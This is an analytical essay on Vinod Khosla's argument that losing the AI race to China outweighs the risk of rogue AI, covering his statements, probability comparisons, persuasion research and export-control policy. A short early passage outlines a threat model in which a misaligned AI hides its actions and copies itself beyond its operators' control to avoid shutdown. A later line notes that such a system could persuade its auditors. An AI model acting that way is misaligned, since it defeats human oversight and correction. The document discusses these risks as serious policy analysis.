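# Vinod Khosla's view that China is a greater AI risk than rogue AI

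## Who Khosla is and what he has said about China and AI

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who made one of the earliest large investments in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has argued that the West should fear losing the race in artificial intelligence (AI) to China far more than it should fear an AI system that turns on humanity. Other Silicon Valley leaders share his worry about China, though some take the risk of rogue AI more seriously than he does.

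Khosla came to the United States from India in 1976. He co-founded Daisy Systems and then, in 1982, the computer maker Sun Microsystems, serving as its first chief executive. He joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 1986 and started his own, Khosla Ventures, in 2004, according to Albergotti's *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'* (2023). Forbes ranked him first on its 2026 Midas List of venture investors, according to Business Today's *Vinod Khosla seeks Chief of Staff for high stakes role* (2026). He also backed some of the first American solar start-ups and lost money when China upset the economics of that market, according to the Financial Times editor Richard Waters.

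In 2019 Khosla became OpenAI's first institutional investor, putting in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. By March 2026 a new financing round had valued the company at $780 billion, as Gordon reported in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (2026). The investment looked odd at the time because OpenAI had been a nonprofit and the sum was twice any first investment Khosla had made in forty years. He sent his own investors a letter of apology. He told this story on a podcast, which Fortune transcribed in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), and gave China as one of his reasons for investing. He said Google had good AI, but Baidu, the Chinese search company, had opened a lab down the road from Google and was "stealing all their best people", so he thought the West needed another effort.

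Khosla was recalling this seven years later, and as an investor in OpenAI he has an obvious interest in arguments against slowing AI down. That is a good reason to check his argument, but not enough reason to ignore it. There is also some evidence that he means it. He has kept his firm out of China, while a rival, Sequoia, did very well there from ByteDance and Alibaba. His reasons were partly commercial (Beijing favors Chinese start-ups) and partly a dislike of the government's values.

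### Rogue AI, and why "sentient" is the wrong word

Khosla usually calls the danger he plays down "sentient AI". Most safety researchers would not use that term, because sentience is the ability to feel, and a machine could be very dangerous without feeling anything.

Researchers worry about how an AI system might behave, which doesn't depend on whether it has an inner life. A company might train a system to achieve some goal and end up with one that pursues something slightly different. If the system is capable enough, it may work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal. It could then hide what it is doing, or copy itself to computers its operators don't control.

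Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It ranges in severity, and a chatbot that flatters people who wanted honest advice is a mild case. A rogue AI is a system, sentient or not, that pursues its own aims against human interests. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defines AI safety as long-term concern about "alignment and hostile superintelligence", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

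Khosla knows the vocabulary of AI alignment, since his firm, Khosla Ventures, describes its OpenAI investment as a bet on "beneficial, human-aligned intelligence". But he calls the risk "sentient AI", and anyone who thinks conscious machines are far off can easily dismiss that without considering misalignment.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to rule the world permanently would arguably count under the second part of that definition. Khosla mostly describes a milder outcome, in which China overtakes the West in wealth and influence and its political system spreads. So when he ranks China above rogue AI, he is often comparing a more likely loss with a larger one, and he does not say how he weighs likelihood against size.

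### From values to asteroids: 2023

In his interview with Albergotti, published on March 29, 2023, Khosla talked only about China and had not yet begun comparing it with rogue AI. He said the technology race would settle which political philosophy dominated the planet, and that this was "higher stakes than a war or a cyber war". By 2050, he said, either Western or Chinese values would be gaining ground. He was almost polite about the other side: "I'm not critiquing their philosophy. I just don't want it to win."

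Two weeks later he repeated the message at Stanford University, in a conversation with Laura Stone of the US State Department. Stanford FSI's *Are the US and China Destined for a "Tech War?"* (2023) billed his subject as a "20-Year Tech War". According to Stanford APARC's *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*, he told the audience that the West could not assume it would win, and named the spread of open-source technology as one factor that might decide the outcome.

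In March 2023, a group of executives and academics published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in the development of the most advanced AI. Prakash noted in *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks* (2023) that it had over 27,000 signatories by early May. Khosla argued against the pause in a Bloomberg interview that Stars and Stripes reprinted. "We need to win this race," he said. He warned that China could "take many more risks, make many more errors", and that the United States should not take its lead for granted. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and Khosla was "80%" inclined to suspect that Musk wanted the pause so his own companies could catch up.

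In March, Khosla had used the China argument to forecast the balance of power. In May, he also used it to reject a safety proposal. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had used it the same way the previous month, when he said that a pause would "simply benefit China".

At Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco on December 12, 2023, Khosla said China was a higher risk than sentient AI by "orders of magnitude". OpenAI's board had recently fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, and Khosla was still angry. He said that "misinformed board members" had been "applying the wrong religion". He thought the "doomers", who feared an AI catastrophe, were looking at the wrong risks. He granted that sentient AI might kill humanity, but said this was about as likely as an asteroid destroying everyone and called it "sort of not worthy of a conversation", as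 Robison reported in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (2023).

Taken literally, "orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, but Khosla offered no figures, and the phrase is probably best read as emphasis. Gordon and Murray, in *Billionaire tech investor Vinod Khosla says he's more worried about China* (2023), give a fuller version of the remark, in which he first allowed that AI, like any new technology, has "some disadvantages". The danger from China that he described on stage, thousands of AI bots working on individual voters to sway elections, was also fairly modest compared with human extinction.

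### The same ranking in writing

Khosla also made the comparison in an essay on his firm's website, *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*. "Techno-economic war" is his name for the whole contest between the West and China over technology, wealth and influence. On stage he had rated the risks from an asteroid and from sentient AI as about equal, but in the essay he thought the asteroid risk was "likely larger". He rated the risk of China "destroying our system" as "significantly larger" still.

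On that point Khosla is, if anything, more dismissive of rogue AI in the essay than in his stage remark, but on everything else he is less so. He wrote that much had been published about the risks of AI and that "these risks are real". He wanted a substantial increase in research and investment in safety technologies, while opposing aggressive regulation. His support for that spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem does not merit a conversation.

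The essay is undated, so it is unclear which version came first. Khosla mentioned the war in Ukraine, which puts the essay after February 2022, and objected to "calls for slowdown", which suggests that the open letter of March 2023 was already out. He treated China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 as the current one. The asteroid and the bots that persuade voters both match his conference remarks of December 2023. The essay therefore most likely dates from 2023 or 2024. Without a firmer date, the gap between "not worthy of a conversation" and "these risks are real" cannot count as a change of mind in either direction. It may only reflect the difference between how he speaks on stage and how he writes.

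### From 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Khosla appeared with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technologists and lawmakers focused on national security. According to the summary in Upstream's *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024), the winner of the AI race would gain economic and military control over Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. The summary also compares AI to the atomic bomb and raises the question of whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project.

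That September he published a long paper on the utopia he expects from AI. According to Albergotti in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, he took on naysayers, including politicians and the Screen Actors Guild, and obstacles such as conflict and broken supply chains.

Khosla repeated the ranking in a set of slides in May 2025. "The real nightmare is losing to bad regimes, not rogue code," he wrote in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2025). On another slide he asked whether sentient AI was really the greatest danger among risks that also included asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons. On the next he listed three "AI autonomy's risks", existential risk, AI supremacy and China, and called China the biggest. China is an odd fit for that category, because AI autonomy means systems acting on their own, whereas people remain in charge when the Chinese government uses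 AI for its own purposes.

In the slides, Khosla kept both of his earlier attitudes to safety. He called talk of doom "a first-world luxury of ivy-league academics", but said society should "overfund" safety as long as it did not stop progress. This is close to his position in the essay, and his considered view seems to be that society should fund safety research but not slow AI down for it.

When Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, interviewed Khosla for the March 2026 podcast, neither of them mentioned rogue AI. She asked what mattered most in getting to a utopia rather than a dystopia, and he complained about a German rule that keeps robots from working in shops on Sundays, then warned of social breakdown if governments neglect people who lose their jobs. He was as firm as ever on China, saying, "We are in a techno-economic war with China." Although he disagrees with the Trump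 administration on most things, he said he "mostly" agreed with its AI policy, and a few minutes later that he agreed with "all" of it.

Khosla's claim that "whoever wins the AI race will win the economic race" appears almost word for word in Fortune's reports of December 2023 and March 2026. His account of what China would do with the victory has changed more. At the Hill and Valley Forum he had mentioned military control, but when Shontell asked whether the danger lay in ideology or in weapons, he answered that it was "fundamentally about socioeconomic influence" and did not mention the military. He even said he could not argue that the Chinese system was a bad one, only that he preferred democracy.

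His forecasts for AI have moved much further. In March 2023 he expected AI to be capable of 80 percent of all jobs in 25 years, or around 2048. In the essay he expected it to reach 80 percent of 80 percent of economically valuable work, or 64 percent, within twenty years. In the 2025 slides he expected roughly that level by 2030, and in March 2026 he kept to that date, calling it "four years away". The measures differ slightly between statements, but the timetable shrank by well over a decade. A shorter timetable makes the race with China more urgent and leaves less time to learn how to keep very capable systems under control. Khosla has drawn only the first of these conclusions in public.

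In June 2026, Khosla discussed US-China competition, among other topics, with the podcaster Sam Harris in Harris's *When Robots Take Over* (2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which topped a coding leaderboard within a day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed over-regulation for America's loss of ground. Khosla agreed and added that immigration policy was "scaring away brilliant talent", according to TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (2026).

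In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development, and Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that both men supported it. In 2023, Khosla could attribute such a call to a competitor who had fallen behind. That explanation doesn't fit Altman well, because he runs the company Khosla backed, and Khosla had praised his values as recently as March. No public response from Khosla is known as of early December 2026.

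## Why Khosla thinks losing to China is the greater danger

Khosla made his case most fully in a 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, which shares several paragraphs with his essay on the techno-economic war. He reused the title for his slides the next year. According to Lichtenberg's *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026), Khosla was still sending readers to the 2024 essay in July 2026, when he answered Musk's prediction that money will soon stop mattering.

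### The argument step by step

The strongest version of the argument, drawn from both essays, the slides and his talk at Stanford, goes like this:

1. AI multiplies labor and expertise. Khosla compares it to the steam engine, which freed people from relying on their own muscles and on animals. AI would do the same for thinking and, through robots, for most manual work, so the country that leads in AI would grow faster in almost every industry at once.
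2. The leader can afford to give expertise away. Once an AI doctor exists, treating one more patient costs very little, wherever the patient lives. In March 2026 Khosla said the United States could offer a free doctor to "everybody on the planet" within two or three years, according to Munis (2026), in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*.
3. Influence follows, and then values. Developing countries will badly want these services, and whoever supplies them gains soft power there, as he argued in the talk that Stanford APARC summarized. He expects the winner to "likely anoint the world's political system".
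4. China may deploy AI faster. People who lose their jobs to AI will resist it, and in a democracy they can vote. Khosla expects Beijing to use "Tiananmen-style tactics" instead. The West could therefore invent the better technology and still lose.
5. Nobody could restrain an authoritarian winner. The head of a technology company needs customers and answers to shareholders and a board, while Xi Jinping can suppress dissent. One of Khosla's slides asks, "who's scarier, zuck or xi?"
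6. Waiting for China to weaken would not help. If an aging population, slower growth and heavy debt cause China to peak within a decade, Khosla thinks its leaders will become more desperate and more dangerous. He calls this the opposite of a Thucydides Trap, the theory that war threatens when a rising power is about to overtake the dominant one.
7. Rogue AI is a small risk by comparison, and researchers can work on it during the race. Heavy regulation or a pause would cost the West its lead, and he thinks nobody could check whether China was keeping to a treaty. Slowing down would therefore reduce a small risk by increasing a large one.

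This is a better argument than the remark about asteroids suggests. It assumes only that countries tend to listen to whoever provides things they need, not that China is plotting world conquest. Health care is one such need. Khosla cites a two-decade-old finding in *The Lancet* that more effective primary care could prevent 63% of child deaths in the 42 countries where most of them occur, or about six million a year. An AI doctor can't supply antibiotics or a clinic, so it would prevent only some of these deaths, but a government that provided one would still earn a lot of goodwill.

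### Where the chain is weak

The most doubtful part of Khosla's argument is that exporting AI spreads the exporter's values. At Stanford, he complained that open-source technology lets foreign countries take the benefits without changing their values. If so, supplying AI is not enough to spread values. The supplier also needs a hold over the customer, such as the power to withdraw or alter the service. A health ministry whose clinics depended on servers in Shanghai might well hesitate to criticize Beijing, but it would have much less reason to hesitate if it had downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on its own computers. Gordon noted that Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is hard to see what political influence China gets from that.

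Khosla also relies on two views of AI that are hard to reconcile. In response to the fear that a few companies will control AI, he says the tools are becoming so cheap and easy to use that individuals and small teams can build their own systems, so no single firm could monopolize AI. But he describes competition with China as a race with one winner, who gets "unconstrained power". If a small company can build useful AI, then presumably Brazil or Indonesia can too, and coming second to China would be bad but not disastrous. The two views might be compatible if, for instance, the most advanced systems need so much computing power that only the largest countries can build them, but that would bring back the worry about a few dominant companies.

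His point about decline implies that China is dangerous whether it rises or declines. That could be true, but it would mean that no news about the Chinese economy could reassure him. A desperate government would also be more likely to release AI systems without testing them properly. Some of the danger Khosla expects from a declining China would therefore come from rogue AI, which he counts as a separate and much smaller risk.

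### The asteroid arithmetic

At the Fortune conference, Khosla likened the risk of sentient AI to that of an asteroid and blamed the press for exaggerating the danger because "it's so sci-fi" (Beltran, 2023, *Vinod Khosla sees risk ahead*). Asteroids are one of the few existential risks for which reasonable figures exist, so his comparison can be quantified.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million. A rough check gives a similar figure, since the impact that killed off the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago, and if such impacts happen about once in a hundred million years, the chance of one in any given century is about one in a million.

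Suppose the chance of extinction by rogue AI this century is also one in a million. Khosla's "orders of magnitude" claim would then hold if the chance of China "destroying our system" were just one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Even someone who worries little about China could accept that estimate. For the chance to be a thousand times higher, it would need to be only one in 1,000.

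The asteroid premise is therefore doing nearly all the work. The China risk needed to keep the hundredfold gap grows with the risk from rogue AI:

| Chance of catastrophe from rogue AI this century | Chance of losing to China needed for a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | Certainty |

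Above one in 100, the claim becomes impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. Khosla could still say that China was the more likely danger, but not by orders of magnitude. Readers who reject his ranking probably disagree mainly about the first column, and his steps about doctors, influence and values have no bearing on that.

An asteroid is also an odd comparison for AI. Scientists can estimate impact rates from craters and telescope surveys, and the rate hardly changes from one century to the next. There is no such record for machines more capable than people. The risk from AI also depends on how capable the systems become, and Khosla expects them to be able to do most jobs by 2030.

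He offers some reasons for optimism in the 2024 essay. There will be many AI systems, so they are unlikely to all turn on humanity at once. Developers can train models on human feedback, and researchers are learning to see what goes on inside them. He cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that current systems have no goals of their own. He also cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who proposes building AI that is unsure of its objectives and so keeps asking for human approval. Khosla also wants "off switches", after suitable research. These reasons suggest the problem may be solvable, but they come nowhere near establishing a chance of one in a million. Khosla wrote that safety is "not automatic or guaranteed".

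In the same essay, Khosla called a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" probably the most significant threat that AI poses, and said people must take it seriously. He then called it a small risk and ranked falling behind China far above it. Perhaps he counts China as a threat from people rather than from AI, which would remove the contradiction. His asteroid claim is also weaker in this essay. He says only that the risk of an asteroid or a pandemic "also exists", whereas in the essay on the techno-economic war he rated the asteroid risk higher than the risk of rogue AI. The weaker claim is true, but it doesn't show how likely rogue AI is.

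### Comparing two different losses

The two losses differ in size as well as likelihood. People living under foreign domination may one day free themselves, as Eastern Europeans did after four decades of Soviet control. Humanity could not recover from extinction, and it might not recover from a permanent dictatorship either.

A common way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. By that method China is the greater danger only if

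*chance of losing to China ÷ chance of extinction by AI > badness of extinction ÷ badness of losing to China*

If, purely for illustration, the chance of losing to China is one in 10 and rogue AI is as unlikely as an asteroid strike, then losing to China is 100,000 times as likely as extinction by AI. China is then the greater danger unless extinction is more than 100,000 times as bad, and many people would accept Khosla's ranking on those terms. If the chance of extinction by AI is one in 100, losing to China is only ten times as likely. Anyone who thinks the death of everybody is more than ten times as bad as a world led by Beijing should then rank rogue AI first, even though it is less likely.

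Critics can't refute Khosla just by pointing out that extinction would be worse than losing to China. If he is right that rogue AI is about as unlikely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid, he can agree with them and still consider China the greater risk.

### A hundred million bots

Most of the harm Khosla expects from China is diffuse and decades away, but election interference is the exception. At the Fortune conference he said he would be surprised if there weren't "100 million or more bots" talking one-on-one with American voters before the 2024 election. Beltran reports that he put the chance that they would be influential at 95%, though Fortune inserted the words "China bots" into that quotation. Oreskovic (2023), in *An army of 100 million bots and deepfakes*, applied the same 95% to generative AI in general, a much safer prediction. When Khosla discussed the 2024 election in that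 year's essay, the interference he mentioned was Russian.

He was right that AI would become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, compared with a control conversation, the AI increased real donations to charity by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

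The AI's advantage came from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which would help a propagandist. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did only as well as the debaters, even after the debaters had received coaching. Bots posing as ordinary people on social media would probably face similar limits, but a campaign with the equivalent of one elite debater per voter would still be formidable.

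*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

However, the participants in these studies had agreed to take part, unlike the voters in Khosla's scenario. He also imagines bots "surreptitiously" influencing people in private conversations. Kalla (2026) tested something close to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted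 attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

A one-point shift could decide a very close election if it carried over to votes and if a foreign government controlled the chatbot that most voters used every day, but those are large conditions. Even open persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

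Getting voters to listen at all may be the hardest part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied continued the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, 100 million bots texting one voter each would get 1.7 million replies and at most 340,000 long conversations, spread over the whole country. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and lost heavily, but this is weaker evidence because they might have lost by more without it.

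Foreign operations have not clearly done better. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns that used ChatGPT, including Chinese ones. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, according to Tadepalli. Those operations used much weaker models than today's, and a very successful operation might go unnoticed. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubted that AI's advantage in the lab carries over to the real world, but thought its powers of persuasion were much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thought that real influence might be harder to achieve.

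Khosla expects everyone to have a personal AI agent that protects them from manipulation, and he dismisses fears of mass manipulation as depending on a "far-fetched" single AI overlord. He makes these points when arguing against pessimists rather than about China, but if such agents can protect people from advertisers and deepfakes, they should be some use against Chinese bots too.

Persuasive AI also adds to the risk of rogue AI, which Khosla ranks lower. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that a system with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on its auditors. Auditors can't ignore the AI the way a voter can ignore a text message from a stranger, because their job requires them to read what it writes.

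## What he wants done: export controls, closed models and skilled immigration

Khosla thinks leadership in technology is worth a "wartime mobilization". He would keep the best American AI away from China, bring more skilled people to the United States, and leave AI companies largely unregulated while they race.

### The program

Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, in this case advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes tens of thousands of these chips, so a country that can't buy enough has to train smaller models or wait longer. Khosla wants to control more than hardware, and said in a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI export controls* that the United States should guard state-of-the-art AI "as closely as we control nuclear technology".

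He also wants to ban the open release of the most capable American models. Open release lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it consists of, and run the model themselves, and no government can take back the copies. In an interview with Joaquin (2024), *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, Khosla said he had been lobbying for a ban well before the subject became fashionable, and had talked to senators, the CIA and a national security adviser. He remains "a big fan of open source" in most other areas, according to CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*. He did not explain who would decide which models the ban covers, though the list would change every time a company released a better one.

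Khosla would bar foreign companies from opening AI research offices in the United States, to keep them from hiring away its engineers as he says Baidu tried to do. He made no exception for allies, but he presumably has Chinese companies in mind.

His "talent importation bill" would admit large numbers of highly educated technical workers. He wants Congress to pass it separately from the rest of immigration reform, which is more contentious. This may be the best idea in the program, because a researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco strengthens the United States and weakens China. It is hard to reconcile with secrecy, though. In a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (2026), the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz argues that American labs could never have kept their secrets because so many Chinese citizens work at Google and OpenAI. His claim is too sweeping, but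 a country that wants both more immigrants in its labs and fewer leaks would need to vet people carefully.

Khosla's objections to regulation are mostly practical. He told Albergotti that governments can't match the pay at AI companies, where some engineers earn $1 million three years after a PhD, and can't change policy every six months as the companies change their plans. He would still spend more on safety research, and he doesn't object to every check. He told Joaquin he was encouraged that OpenAI had delayed its latest model by a month or two so national security officials could vet it. Compulsory vetting of this kind would look a lot like the federal pre-approval that David Sacks attacked in a July 2026 post that Khosla endorsed.

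### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

Khosla defended the ban most publicly in an argument on X over the first weekend of March 2024. Musk had just sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its founding agreement, partly by no longer publishing its work. Khosla called the lawsuit a distraction. Marc Andreessen, who runs a rival venture capital firm with Horowitz, accused him in reply of "lobbying to ban open source" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, and said AI was "more serious for national security".

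Andreessen accepted the comparison with the Manhattan Project for the sake of argument. That project had security clearances, constant surveillance and armed guards. AI labs, he wrote, had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and a Chinese spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops. He said he assumed China was already downloading all American AI research every night. If AI really was like the bomb, he argued, the government would have to nationalize OpenAI immediately.

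Andreessen didn't want the scenario to happen. He soon added that every part of it was absurd, because AI is mathematics rather than a weapon and everyone should be free to work on it. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he was mocking closed development and the people he called "AI authoritarians", including Khosla.

Andreessen's argument is stronger against the analogy than against the policy. Private companies build America's fighter jets, and keeping the blueprints secret doesn't require the government to own Lockheed Martin. But Andreessen was right that keeping a technology closed doesn't keep it safe. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did.

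Khosla conceded the point about security. He replied that the government should help every developer of state-of-the-art AI with cybersecurity, and that such protection should be "required", which would amount to a fairly demanding regulation. He then repeated that hostile states were a danger "orders of magnitude" bigger, so AI development should not slow down.

Yann LeCun also complained that some people were lobbying governments to ban open-source AI, partly on national security grounds. Confino describes a suspicion that such arguments are a cover for regulatory capture, in which big companies obtain rules that keep out competitors. Khosla is an obvious suspect because he owns part of OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models and faces price pressure from open ones. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the investor Gavin Baker called it bad news for OpenAI and Anthropic,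 according to TNW.

Khosla answered Andreessen by appealing to patriotism, and later told Joaquin that the ban was an unusual position for someone with his record of supporting open source. Neither reply addresses the conflict of interest. Limiting the ban to state-of-the-art models doesn't remove it either, because OpenAI sells those models. His opponents also had interests at stake. Andreessen's firm had recently led an investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and LeCun worked for Meta, then the leading American publisher of such models. An American ban would also help OpenAI less today than it would have in 2024, since it could not restrict Chinese competitors such as Kimi.

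### Release, theft and distillation

A ban on open release would block only one of the ways American AI reaches China. A Chinese company can also steal a model's weights or copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Theft is the most damaging of these if it succeeds, because the thief gets the whole model, possibly before the public does. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, points out that a finished model is just a large file. If China can copy that file, the money and effort spent making it no longer give America a lead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* identifies models still in testing, and specialized ones that help with AI research, as especially valuable targets. Insiders have already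 taken other secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

Khosla's remark about compulsory cyber protection is the closest he has come to a policy on theft. OpenAI has since done some of what Andreessen said a serious lab would do. In 2025 it was limiting access to sensitive projects to employees on a list, scanning fingerprints at some doors, and keeping parts of its systems physically disconnected from outside networks. It had also hired a former head of security at Palantir and put a retired general, Paul Nakasone, on its board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The secrecy made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

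OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, allegedly built with the help of ChatGPT's outputs. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek used distillation, in which a company opens accounts, sends a model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Fingerprint scanners and closed weights don't prevent this, because the company uses the same service as paying customers.

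Khosla raised part of this problem as early as October 2024, when he told Albergotti that "some of these models can be reverse engineered" while others can't. He noted that OpenAI's new reasoning model did not show how it reached its conclusions, because doing so might give hints about the technology.

In April 2026 the US government accused mostly China-based groups of distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the groups used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. The government promised to share intelligence with American companies and help them develop defenses.

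It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing it much more aggressively in September 2026. The next month, DeepSeek researchers privately estimated that if distillation became impossible, the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine (Parekh, 2026, *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*). Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary whose title asks whether the new model has saved face for Chinese AI, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes the idea that Chinese labs depend on distillation, because it improved despite the crackdown. But Moonshot released the model in October and could have collected training data before September. The DeepSeek estimate is more persuasive, because Chinese researchers had no obvious reason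 to exaggerate to each other how much they depend on American models. Even so, it implies that Chinese labs would still be less than a year behind without distillation.

### Have export controls backfired?

The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in late 2022. Gordon suggests the controls may have set off China's push for self-reliance. Huawei developed partial substitutes for Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese AI companies learned to get strong results from limited hardware. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai had built a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips.

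China is nevertheless very short of computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei's chips would provide roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's. The flagship is only half as powerful as a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason Huawei lags, and Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind through 2030.

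Satellite images also point to this shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's 2022 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

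The export controls may have encouraged China to build its own chips, but they still left it with far less computing power than it could have bought. That is roughly the outcome Khosla would want for the next few years. The controls will have backfired only if Huawei eventually catches up faster than it would have without them, and so far there is little sign of that.

Leaks have been a bigger problem. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips by renting them in data centers outside China, and these chips were vital to training Kimi K3, according to Parekh. Kratsios accused Moonshot of violating the controls, but Parekh describes the rental route through Southeast Asia as legal by design. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close that route with a rule requiring licenses for data centers in five countries if they host advanced chips for Chinese users.

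Khosla seems to have underestimated the risk that Chinese companies could get around export controls by renting chips abroad. When Albergotti asked him in 2024 about selling Nvidia's best chips to the United Arab Emirates, he said that putting a data center in the Middle East was "probably fine", as long as technology still in development stayed at home. His support for Trump's AI policy in March 2026 is also odd, because by then, as Gordon notes, Trump had rolled back some controls and was considering letting Nvidia sell a limited number of AI processors to Chinese customers.

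### Who is to blame for Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its weights eleven days later. The model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

Sacks said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers, state regulations and the push for federal pre-approval of models. This is a weak explanation of Kimi K3. Federal pre-approval was still a proposal, so it could not have held anyone back. Blocked data centers are an obstacle to future growth, but American companies already had far more computing power than Moonshot. Axios also notes that American regulators have no direct control over what a Chinese lab releases.

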